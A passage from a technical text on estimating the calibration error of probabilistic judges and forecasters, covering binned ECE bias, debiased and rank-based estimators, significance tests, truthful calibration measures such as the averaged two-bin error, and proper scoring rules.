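Measuring how far off the score is in practice requires judges whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built such judges from the published outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three collections of photographs. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence and another to its accuracy at each level of confidence, which together determine the true error. They then drew a random sample from the curves, computed its binned error, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bias is the average binned error minus the true error. They used the RMS version of binned error, usually with 15 bins.

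The binned error could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew. The calculation above explains why. When a bin's true gap is 0, its measured gap is all noise. When the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the measured gap almost always has the right sign, and its average size is less than 1 percent too high.

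With 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could score 0.02 instead of zero. Chatterjee and Barber's exact result gives nearly the same figure, 0.022, for 15 bins and evenly spread probabilities. With 200 cases, a score of 0.12 could come from a true error of either 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed.

In the simulations based on the ten classifiers, equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, whichever binned estimator was used. Because the classifiers' confidence was skewed, the lower equal-width bins held few predictions, which made the share of correct answers in them unreliable. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence was less skewed.

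The bias can also lead to a poor choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used fitted curves to estimate which of three methods left the smallest true error. Choosing by the standard binned ECE gave the same method for only three of the classifiers.

### Why no estimator works for every judge

A cleverer formula can reduce these errors but cannot guarantee an accurate answer. Chatterjee and Barber give a limit that applies to every possible estimator of the squared population error, meaning the average squared gap between stated probability and true frequency. Suppose the judge can state any probability in some interval around *c*. Then, whatever the estimator, the worst-case difference between its expected value and the truth is at least

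*c*(1 − *c*)/2

At *c* = 0.5, this is 0.125. The sample size does not appear in the bound, so collecting more labels does not help.

The proof compares two situations that an auditor cannot tell apart. In both, the judge gives every case a different probability, all very close to 0.5. In the first, a fair coin decides the outcome each time a case comes up, so the judge is calibrated and its squared calibration error is 0. In the second, the cases come from a fixed stock of a billion, and a single coin toss has already settled the outcome of each one. Each stated probability belongs to only one case, so the true frequency at that probability is 0 or 1, and the squared gap between the two is 0.25 everywhere.

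In either situation, an auditor who draws 1,000 cases will see 1,000 different probabilities near 0.5, with outcomes that look like coin tosses. The auditor could tell the situations apart only by drawing the same case twice and comparing the outcomes, and the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Any estimator must therefore give practically the same answer in both situations, although the right answers are 0 and 0.25. The best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each. For the ordinary ECE, the right answers are 0 and 0.5, so the best compromise is off by 0.25.

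The second situation is contrived, and an auditor can rule it out by assuming that the true frequency does not jump wildly as the stated probability changes. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) makes such assumptions and derives upper bounds on the calibration error that hold with high probability. One assumption limits only the total amount by which the true frequency can rise and fall over the whole scale. This weak assumption still allows some very odd curves, so the auditor needs more data. A stronger assumption limits how steep the curve can be.

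The theorem also does not apply to a judge that uses only a few distinct values, because the auditor can then group the cases by value.

### Subtracting the bias

Noise inflates a squared gap by a predictable amount. If a judge states the value *s* in *n*ₛ cases, and the share of yes outcomes is *ȳ*ₛ, then chance adds on average the variance of *ȳ*ₛ to the squared gap. The data provide an unbiased estimate of that variance, *ȳ*ₛ(1 − *ȳ*ₛ)/(*n*ₛ − 1). The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts it:

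Σ (*n*ₛ/*N*) × [ (*s* − *ȳ*ₛ)² − *ȳ*ₛ(1 − *ȳ*ₛ)/(*n*ₛ − 1) ]

Suppose a judge gives 20 answers a probability of 0.8 and 14 of them are correct. The gap is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The correction is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011, and subtracting it gives an estimate of −0.001. A gap this size is about what chance would produce. True squared errors are never negative, but routinely reporting negative estimates as 0 brings back some of the upward bias.

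Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of labels needed. To estimate the squared calibration error of a judge with *B* distinct values to within half its true size, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of labels roughly proportional to *B*, while the corrected one needs a number roughly proportional to √*B*. The biases of the separate values are all positive, so they add up, whereas the errors left after the subtraction have random signs and partly cancel. In a test on a recalibrated CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 bins per class, the corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the error measured on all 7,000 held-out images. With ten bins, the results were mixed, although the correction avoided some very bad estimates.

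No such simple formula is available for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, so Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating its bias by simulation. The auditor replaces each bin's share of yes outcomes with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the observed share, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this many times. The auditor then estimates the bias as the average simulated ECE minus the observed ECE, and subtracts this estimate from the observed ECE. The method worked well in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it a heuristic and offer no guarantee.

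This correction removes far too little of the bias for a calibrated judge. The simulation starts from the observed gaps, which already contain noise, and adds independent noise of the same size. The combined noise has √2 times the standard deviation of the original, so the estimated bias is on average only √2 − 1, or 41 percent, of the real bias. Subtracting this estimate would lower an expected score of 0.06 only to about 0.035.

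### Choosing the number of bins from the data

Roelofs and colleagues propose another remedy, the monotonic sweep, which assumes that a sensible judge should not be less accurate when it is more confident. The auditor starts with two equal-mass bins and checks that the share of correct verdicts does not fall from one bin to the next. The auditor then tries three bins, four, and so on until the check fails. The failure suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to show, so the auditor computes the score with the previous number of bins.

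In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30 percent smaller than the debiased estimator's when both used equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, where the best number of bins was four or fewer and the sweep tended to select a poor number. Choosing a recalibration method with the sweep gave the same result as choosing with the fitted curves for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard score.

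The comparison somewhat favors the sweep, because every accuracy curve that Roelofs and colleagues fitted rises steadily with confidence, as the method requires. The sweep can fail when a judge's accuracy doesn't follow this pattern. For example, the earlier judge gave 100 verdicts each at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, of which 85, 70 and 85 were correct. With three bins the accuracies are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.85, so the sweep treats the real dip in accuracy as noise and stops at two bins. If the verdicts at 0.80 split evenly between those two bins, both have an accuracy of 0.80, with average confidences of 0.767 and 0.833. The RMS error is then 0.033, compared with 0.082 when the verdicts are grouped by value.

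### Multiplying the errors of neighbouring cases

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, rankECE, uses no bins. The auditor sorts the cases by stated probability, computes each case's error *Y* − *p*, multiplies it by the error of the next case in the list, and adds up the products:

rankECE = (1/*N*) × Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ₊₁)

where the sum runs from the first case in the sorted list to the last but one. Neighbouring cases have almost the same stated probability, so if the judge is overconfident there, both errors tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. If the judge is calibrated, the two errors are unrelated and the products average 0. No case's error is ever multiplied by itself, which is what creates the bias in a squared gap.

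Take five verdicts with confidences from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Confidence | Correct? | Error | Product with next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | no | −0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | no | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.1 | – |

The products sum to 0, so rankECE is 0. Putting each verdict in its own bin and averaging the squared gaps would give 0.23. If the verdict at 0.8 had been wrong, its error would have been −0.8, and rankECE would have been 0.12. This jump from a single outcome shows that five cases are far too few for a real audit.

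The result is in squared units, so its square root is comparable with an RMS error. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the result's expected value is between 0 and the squared population error. With at least four cases, the expected value is 0 only if the judge is perfectly calibrated. It falls short of the squared population error by at most (*V* + 1)/*N*, where *V* is the total amount by which the judge's true error rises and falls over the scale.

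They illustrate this with a judge whose probabilities alternate between too low and too high by the same amount, *c*, switching *m* times. The true squared error is *c*², or 0.04 if *c* = 0.2. If *m* = 100, ten bins would give at most 0.004 even with unlimited data, because the errors cancel. With 10,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.032. But if the switches come faster than the spacing between neighbouring cases, rankECE misses the errors too, as the impossibility result implies some estimators must.

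In simulations with nine artificial accuracy curves, rankECE approached the true error quickly as the sample grew. The binned error stayed too high with *N*/20 bins and missed the more jagged patterns with ten. Chatterjee and Barber also tested four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE was close to the reference value for all four models, while the binned error with ten bins worked well for only two.

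These comparisons were with the uncorrected binned error. In the test on reviews, the reference value was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, but nobody measured how well such an estimate would have done on the small samples. There is reason to think it would have done well. For a calibrated judge with 350 labels and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 for the debiased squared error with ten bins. The rank method is noisier because it uses pairs of single cases rather than groups of 35. It is therefore most attractive when the auditor suspects a jagged pattern of errors and has plenty of data.

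Language models often repeat the same few confidence values, so many cases tie when sorted by confidence. Chatterjee and Barber suggest averaging over all orders of the tied cases. When every value has many cases, this averaging makes rankECE almost identical to the debiased estimator, because nearly all the products come from pairs with the same stated probability.

### Testing a score against a simulated calibrated judge

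An auditor who only wants to know whether a score could be due to luck does not need an unbiased estimate. It is enough to compute what a perfectly calibrated judge would have scored on the same cases. The steps are simple:

1. Keep the judge's stated probabilities as they are.
2. For each case, draw an artificial outcome that is 1 with the stated probability and 0 otherwise. By construction, the judge is calibrated for these outcomes.
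3. Compute the score exactly as for the real outcomes, with the same bins and the same treatment of ties. If the method chooses the bins from the data, as the sweep does, let it choose again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count how many of the simulated scores are at least as high as the real one. With *k* such scores out of *R*, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*R* + 1).

For the judge with 350 labels, ten equal-mass bins and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2, the simulated scores would average about 0.06, and 5 percent of them would exceed about 0.085. A real score of 0.07 would be unremarkable, but 0.10 would be good evidence of miscalibration. With 24 labels and four bins, the 5 percent threshold is about 0.24, so even a score of 0.2 would be compatible with perfect calibration.

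Subtracting the simulated average from the real score would underestimate a miscalibrated judge's true error, because the upward bias is smaller for such a judge.

For rankECE, the auditor can skip the simulation when the sample is large. Chatterjee and Barber show that for a calibrated judge, √*N* × rankECE, divided by the square root of the average of *p*²(1 − *p*)², approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A ratio above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level.

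The simulation treats outcomes as independent once the stated probabilities are fixed. If an AI judge grades 50 answers to the same question, or a forecaster gives 50 probabilities for the same election, the outcomes tend to be correlated. Real scores then vary more than the simulated ones, and the test raises too many false alarms. Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 also need a separate check. Every simulated outcome at a confidence of 1 is correct, so a single wrong verdict there shows that the judge is not perfectly calibrated, even if it barely changes the overall score.

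A miscalibrated judge can still score below the threshold. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often such tests miss miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the tests reliably detected only errors above 10 points.

The choice of score also affects what a test can detect. Suppose a judge is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere and we have 350 labels. By the normal approximation, the test with ten bins would detect this about 85 percent of the time, and the rankECE test only about 30 percent. A test with a single bin, which compares average confidence with overall accuracy, would detect it about 98 percent of the time. But the single-bin test would miss a judge whose confidence is 0.1 too high on half of its cases and 0.1 too low on the other half.

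## How uninformative or untruthful predictors get low calibration error

Judge B has a lower calibration error than Judge A, 0 against 0.05, although Judge A is more useful to a teacher. More labels or better bins would not change this order. Judge A could also reach 0 by lowering its two confidence levels from 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.90 and 0.50, which would still show which verdicts are more likely to be right. But it could equally reach 0 by reporting 0.70 for every verdict, and a teacher would lose that information.

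Calibration therefore does not measure information, and an informed judge can at best tie with a constant predictor. When the auditor has only a sample, a judge that reports the true probability of every case will also usually get a higher calibration error than it would by hiding this information.

### Estimators that know little and score well

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty *d*, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each answer was correct with probability 1 − *d*. They compared four ways of assigning confidence to the answers. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better).

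| Confidence in each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − *d* | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Randomly 1 or 0, with probability 1 − *d* of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimator in the second row uses only the question, not the answer. Its ECE is nearly perfect, and it ranks well because hard questions get more wrong answers. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, so it wouldn't help a teacher mark thirty answers to one question. Xia and colleagues call such an estimator uninformative in practice. That is too harsh, because a teacher could still use it to decide which questions to recheck, and 1 − *d* is the best possible estimate without reading the answers. The constant 0.5 is useless for both purposes, yet its ECE is as low as the perfect estimator's.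 To detect both estimators, Xia and colleagues add a measure of how much the confidence changes between answers with different meanings, on which both score 0.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, make a similar comparison for a language model that is right half the time. They also compute the value of the decisions each estimator leads to. A user trusts an output if its confidence exceeds a threshold *τ*. Trusting a correct output earns 1 − *τ* and rejecting an incorrect one earns *τ*, so mistaken trust matters more when the threshold is high. An estimator's utility is the amount earned as a fraction of what a perfect estimator would earn, averaged over all thresholds.

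| Estimator | ECE | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random number between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.73 |

The second estimator separates right from wrong outputs perfectly but has the worst ECE of the four. The ECE correctly measures its calibration, since outputs with a confidence of 0.75 are always right and their confidence is therefore 0.25 too low. A user who requires 90 percent certainty would never trust any of them. Recalibration could fix this estimator completely by changing 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0, but it could not make the constant estimator informative.

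A milder version of this happens with real models. Subramani and colleagues tested six language models on three tasks, including writing correct calls to software functions. On that task, the models' own token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.22 (on a smoothed version of ECE) and a utility of 0.53. Standard recalibration reduced the error to 0.02 and raised the utility to 0.78. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations had a higher error (0.06) but also a higher utility (0.88). An auditor who chose by calibration error would have picked the recalibrated probabilities, which were less useful. However, the differences in calibration error between the two approaches were not statistically significant, while the gain in utility was.

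The recalibrated probabilities were close to the base rate, and on a summarisation task they almost always equalled it. If a model's raw confidence carries little information about whether an output is correct, its calibrated version has to stay near the base rate, so this result is not a fault of recalibration.

### Why a truthful judge scores worse on a sample

In these examples, the constant predictor does at least as well as a perfectly informed judge. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which it does much better. *T* cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One judge knows and reports each true probability, while another always reports 0.5.

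Suppose the auditor groups cases by their exact stated probability. The first judge never repeats a number, so every case is alone in its group and the observed frequency is 0 or 1. For a stated probability of 0.6, the gap is either 0.4 or 0.6. No gap can be smaller than 1/3, and the average is about 0.48 however many cases there are. The second judge's cases all share one group, so its score is the difference between 0.5 and the overall share of yes outcomes. For *T* cases, that averages about 0.4/√*T*, or 0.013 when *T* is 1,000. Even a miscalibrated judge that always gave 0.51 would average only about 0.015.

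Binning narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with *m* bins and *n* cases, a truthful judge's score is on the order of √(*m*/*n*), while a constant predictor's is on the order of 1/√*n*. Take 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten equal-width bins. The truthful judge's expected score is about 0.03. A judge that outputs 0.5 every time has an expected score of about 0.01, because all its cases fall into one large bin, where the noise averages out.

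Hartline and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the example. Take any set of forecasts and any outcomes, and replace every forecast by the average of all the forecasts. The calibration error never goes up. For binned ECE the proof takes one line. Write *w*ᵦ for the share of cases in bin *b* and *g*ᵦ for the signed gap there. The size of an average cannot exceed the average size, so

Σ *w*ᵦ |*g*ᵦ| ≥ |Σ *w*ᵦ *g*ᵦ| = |*p̄* − *ȳ*|

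where *p̄* is the average forecast and *ȳ* is the overall share of yes outcomes. The left-hand side is the judge's binned ECE. The right-hand side is what the judge would have scored by saying *p̄* every time.

Averaging would cut Judge C's score with 15 bins from 0.465 to 0.003, and Judge D's score with ten bins from 0.49 to 0. Judge A's would stay at 0.05, since its errors all have the same sign. A judge can average its forecasts without any information about the outcomes. The theorem also covers the population ECE, its squared version, and two measures designed to avoid ECE's faults: the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration (how much a judge's probabilities must change, on average, to become calibrated).

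The proof assumes that identical forecasts share a bin. Equal-mass binning is one common exception because it can split them across bins, as it did with Judge B's 1,000 verdicts at 0.70. The constant forecast then loses its advantage.

A measure is truthful if its expected value on a sample is lowest when the judge reports the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues point out that truthfulness matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. A doctor whose employer audits tumour forecasts with binned ECE has a reason not to report their honest opinion. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model has the lowest ECE will unintentionally drift towards less informative versions.

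### Forecasts made one after another

So far the judge has stated all its probabilities before learning any outcome. A weather forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and this feedback makes it even easier to be well calibrated without knowledge. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) credits the central result to Foster and Vohra, who proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an adversary who has seen all the earlier forecasts chooses each outcome to make the forecaster look bad.

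Later authors found simpler methods. One uses no information about the weather except a record of whether it rained after each past forecast, kept separately for each probability on a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Forecasts of 0 can only have been too low and forecasts of 1 can only have been too high, so there are two neighbours on the grid, say 0.3 and 0.4, where the lower has been too low so far and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If it rains, picking 0.4 improves the record for 0.4, while picking 0.3 worsens the record for 0.3. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The adversary doesn't know which number the forecaster will pick, so it cannot keep making the records worse.

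Foster and Vohra's method guarantees that expected ECE shrinks at least as fast as 1 over the cube root of the number of forecasts, up to a constant factor. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, report that later work has improved this rate slightly, and that no method can guarantee a rate as fast as 1 over the square root. A forecaster who knows nothing may therefore need many forecasts to look well calibrated, but can eventually do so, which means that good calibration over a long record doesn't prove knowledge.

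A forecaster that knows something about the weather can use that knowledge to cancel calibration error caused by past bad luck. Suppose it has forecast a 50 percent chance of rain on 100 days, and rain fell on 55 of them. If it then knows that the next ten days will be dry, it can still forecast 50 percent on each of them. Rain will then have fallen on 55 of the 110 days with a 50 percent forecast, which is perfect calibration.

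Haghtalab and colleagues turn this trick into a strategy that always gets an ECE of 0. Outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The truthful forecasts are 1/2, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the coin will rarely land on each side exactly 50 times, so the truthful forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 1/2 for the coin. If the coin gives 1, the forecaster says 1/2 again for the certain 0, and if it gives 0, the forecaster says 1/2 for the certain 1. Each block then has one 1 and one 0 among the outcomes forecast at 1/2, so the ECE is exactly 0. But the forecaster has said 1/2 for 100 outcomes it knew for certain, which doubles its mean squared error.

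The incentive to misreport extends beyond this artificial example with blocks. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that for any independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy achieves a far lower smooth calibration error than reporting the true probabilities.

They propose a remedy called the subsampled smooth calibration error. The auditor tosses a coin for each forecast to decide whether to keep it, computes the smooth calibration error on the remaining forecasts (about half), and averages the result over all possible outcomes of the tosses. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it cannot reliably cancel them. In the example with blocks of three, the strategy gains nothing. With either forecaster, each block adds 1/2 to the total error a quarter of the time, subtracts 1/2 a quarter of the time, and leaves it unchanged half of the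 time, so the expected scores are identical.

In general, their theorem guarantees that the truthful forecaster's expected score is at most a constant multiple of the best achievable score, but it doesn't give a value for the constant. If the constant were 2, a forecaster might still halve its expected score by misreporting.

The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration. A judge that gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, yet its Brier score stays at 0.25 however many flips it predicts. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require a calibration measure to be complete and sound as well as truthful. A complete measure shrinks to 0 for a calibrated judge as the sample grows, and a sound one stays above 0 for a miscalibrated judge.

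*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful when forecasts are made in sequence. The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin are followed by ten certain 1s. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses give 0. A truthful forecaster then has ten forecasts of 1/2 that all came out 0 and ten forecasts of 1 that all came out 1, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who kept saying 1/2 would instead have 20 forecasts of 1/2 with ten 0s and ten 1s, which looks perfectly calibrated. Any measure that gives calibrated records lower scores than miscalibrated ones must therefore give the untruthful forecaster the lower score in this rare case. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order. Dewasurendra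 has independently proved similar results.

Such cases are rare, which limits the damage. The chance of the bad start halves with every extra toss. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which a forecaster can gain only a tiny fraction of the score by lying, provided there are enough forecasts. They compute the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for noise (setting negative results to 0), and add a small multiple of the mean squared error.

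The allowance can be large in practice. One version of the formula sets it at 1 over the fourth root of the number of forecasts. With 10,000 forecasts, the calibration part of the measure would therefore ignore any smooth error below 0.1. Even with this allowance, if the formula already holds at that sample size, it permits the truthful forecaster's expected score to be about 20 percent above the best achievable.

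Qiao and Zhao also required that a low score limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts. They proved that a complete measure with this property must sometimes give a truthful forecaster a far higher score than a strategic one. Their own measure, which also discards forecasts at random, avoids such large gaps if some random noise affects the true probabilities.

### Averaged two-bin error

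None of these difficulties with past errors arises when the judge commits to all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes, as an AI model grading a batch of answers does. For this setting, Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), and the auditor computes it as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off *q* between 0 and 1, and split the cases into those with *p* < *q* and those with *p* ≥ *q*.
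2. In each group, add up the signed errors *p* − *Y* and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by *T*², where *T* is the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all values of *q* from 0 to 1.

In symbols,

ATB = average over *q* of (1/*T*²) × [ (Σ₍ₚ﹤𝑞₎ (*p* − *Y*))² + (Σ₍ₚ≥𝑞₎ (*p* − *Y*))² ]

The auditor can do the fourth step without simulation. The groups change only when *q* passes one of the stated probabilities, so the auditor can sort the cases by stated probability and weight each split by the distance between neighbouring probabilities.

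Judge A's signed errors over 1,000 verdicts add up to 25 at 0.55 and 25 at 0.95. Cut-offs between those values make up 0.4 of the scale, and each gives 25² + 25² = 1,250. Any other cut-off leaves all the verdicts in one group and gives 50² = 2,500. The average over all cut-offs is 0.4 × 1,250 + 0.6 × 2,500 = 2,000, and dividing by 1,000² gives an ATB of 0.002. This is in squared units, and its square root is about 0.045.

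For Judges B, C and D, again with 1,000 cases each, ATB is 0, 0.0065 and 0.0024. Judge D's binned ECE was 0.49 or 0, depending on the number of bins. ATB leaves the auditor no such choice, and it stays small because only the few cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51 separate D's two kinds of case. (ATB is also closely related to the smooth calibration error.)

The proof that ATB is truthful uses only the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add. Let *θ* be the true probability of a case and *p* the stated one.

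1. Fix a cut-off and look at one of the two groups. The total error Σ(*p* − *Y*) has an expected value of Σ(*p* − *θ*). Each outcome has variance *θ*(1 − *θ*), so the total has variance Σ*θ*(1 − *θ*).
2. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, which here is (Σ(*p* − *θ*))² + Σ*θ*(1 − *θ*).
3. Add the two groups together. The variance terms now cover every case exactly once, so they sum to the same number wherever the cut-off lies and whatever the judge says.
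4. Averaging over the cut-offs and dividing by *T*² gives

expected ATB = (ATB with *θ* in place of *Y*) + (1/*T*²) Σ *θ*(1 − *θ*)

The judge's report does not affect the last term. The first term is never negative, and it is 0 if the judge reports *p* = *θ*, so no other report has a lower expected score.

The ordinary squared version of binned ECE fails at the third step. It divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin, so noise counts for less in a large bin, and a judge can reduce the effect of noise by moving all its forecasts into one bin. Leaving out that division fixes the problem. Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting error is truthful for every binning method that does not use the outcomes. The monotonic sweep does use them, so the proof does not cover it. With equal-mass bins, the division does no harm because all the bins are the same size. An auditor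 who squares the gaps, uses equal-mass bins and breaks ties at random therefore already has a truthful measure.

When the score is based on a judge's confidence in its chosen label, it needs a further correction if there are more than two labels. A judge that names a label with true probability *θ*, and states *θ* as its confidence, contributes noise of *θ*(1 − *θ*). This noise is 0.25 when *θ* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when *θ* is 0.1, so the judge could lower its score by naming an unlikely label. Lu and colleagues therefore add to the score the share of wrong labels divided by the number of cases. Each case's contribution then becomes proportional to 1 − *θ*², which is smallest for the most likely label.

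They also tested whether truthful errors give steadier rankings. They trained an image classifier on different subsets of CIFAR-100, recalibrated many saved versions of it, and scored them with 5 and with 2,000 bins. Changing the number of bins reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality for the usual binned error, but not for the truthful errors. The truthful errors' ranking is stable partly because it is largely a ranking by predictive quality. A well-calibrated model's truthful error consists almost entirely of the noise term, which is lower for models that predict better.

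### How little the truth gains

A calibration measure is truthful if no report scores better than the true probabilities, but other reports may tie with them. Hartline and colleagues show this with two cases whose true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares a judge that reports those probabilities with one that reports 0.5 for both cases, using ECE (with cases grouped by exact reported value) and ATB.

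| Outcomes | Chance | ECE, truth | ECE, always 0.5 | ATB, truth | ATB, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| 1, 1 | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| 0, 1 | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected score | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The truthful judge's expected ECE is twice that of the constant prediction 0.5, but their expected ATB scores are equal. The constant is the average of the true probabilities, so its expected total error is 0, as is the truthful judge's.

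A real judge would not know the average true probability of the particular cases in the audit, only the base rate in general. Hartline and colleagues prove that when the cases are a random sample, the truth is the only report with the lowest expected ATB. The advantage is very small, however. They show that a calibrated judge's expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by *T*. For the truth, the expected Brier score is the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*). For a judge that always states the base rate, it is higher by the variance of *θ*. The constant therefore loses to the truth by only

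Var(*θ*) / *T*

In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the variance is 1/108, so with 1,000 cases the difference is less than 0.00001.

For Judges A and B, suppose that A's two groups are equally common in general and that their true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.50. The expected ATB on 1,000 fresh verdicts is then:

| Judge | Stated confidence | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.00217 |
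| A, recalibrated | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.00017 |
| B | Always 0.70 | 0.00021 |

Judge A's score is ten times Judge B's, although its Brier score is lower. Recalibration moves A ahead of B, but only by 0.00004. That difference has a standard deviation of about 0.00018 across samples of 1,000 verdicts, more than four times its average, so the constant would often score better by chance. Collecting more verdicts per sample doesn't help, because the difference and its standard deviation both shrink in proportion to 1/*T*. The auditor would need to average results from more than 80 separate samples for the mean difference to reach twice its standard error.

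Dividing the same verdicts into many small batches and averaging their ATB scores would show the difference more clearly. With one verdict per batch, ATB is (*p* − *Y*)², and its average over the batches is the Brier score.

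## Proper scoring rules, and how they separate calibration from resolution

An auditor using the averaged two-bin error needs more than 80,000 verdicts to tell a recalibrated Judge A from Judge B, while one using the Brier score needs about 70. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the judge reports the true probability. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

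A proper score depends on the judge's calibration, on how well the judge separates cases with different outcome rates, and on how hard the cases are to predict. An auditor who wants to measure calibration has to decompose the score into these three parts.

### The Brier score and the log score

For a case with stated probability *p* and outcome *Y*, the two most common rules are

Brier score = (*p* − *Y*)²

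log score = −ln *p* if *Y* = 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) if *Y* = 0

Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950, and I. J. Good published the log score in 1952. An auditor averages either score over all cases, and a lower average is better. A verdict with confidence 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The corresponding log scores are 0.22 and 1.61.

It takes only a few lines to prove that both rules are strictly proper. Let *θ* be the true probability of the event. The expected Brier score is

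*θ*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *θ*)*p*² = (*p* − *θ*)² + *θ*(1 − *θ*)

The judge can influence only the squared term, which is 0 if *p* = *θ* and positive otherwise. The expected log score is

−*θ* ln *p* − (1 − *θ*) ln(1 − *p*)

and its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *θ*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is negative when *p* is below *θ* and positive when *p* is above it, so the minimum is at *p* = *θ*. The same algebra works if *θ* is what the judge believes, so a judge that wants a low score should report its honest opinion.

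Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute error |*p* − *Y*| and the event has a probability of 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 receives only 0.3. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability lies. Judges A and B both have an accuracy of 70 percent.

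The Brier score does distinguish the two judges. At 0.95, Judge A's 450 correct verdicts each receive a penalty of 0.0025, and its 50 wrong ones each receive 0.9025. At 0.55, the penalties are 0.2025 for each of its 250 correct verdicts and 0.3025 for each of its 250 wrong ones. Judge A's average penalty is 0.1725, lower than Judge B's 0.21. Judge A also has the better log score, 0.522 to 0.611, despite its overconfidence.

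### Confident errors

The two scores disagree most about verdicts that are confident and wrong.

| Confidence in a wrong verdict | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

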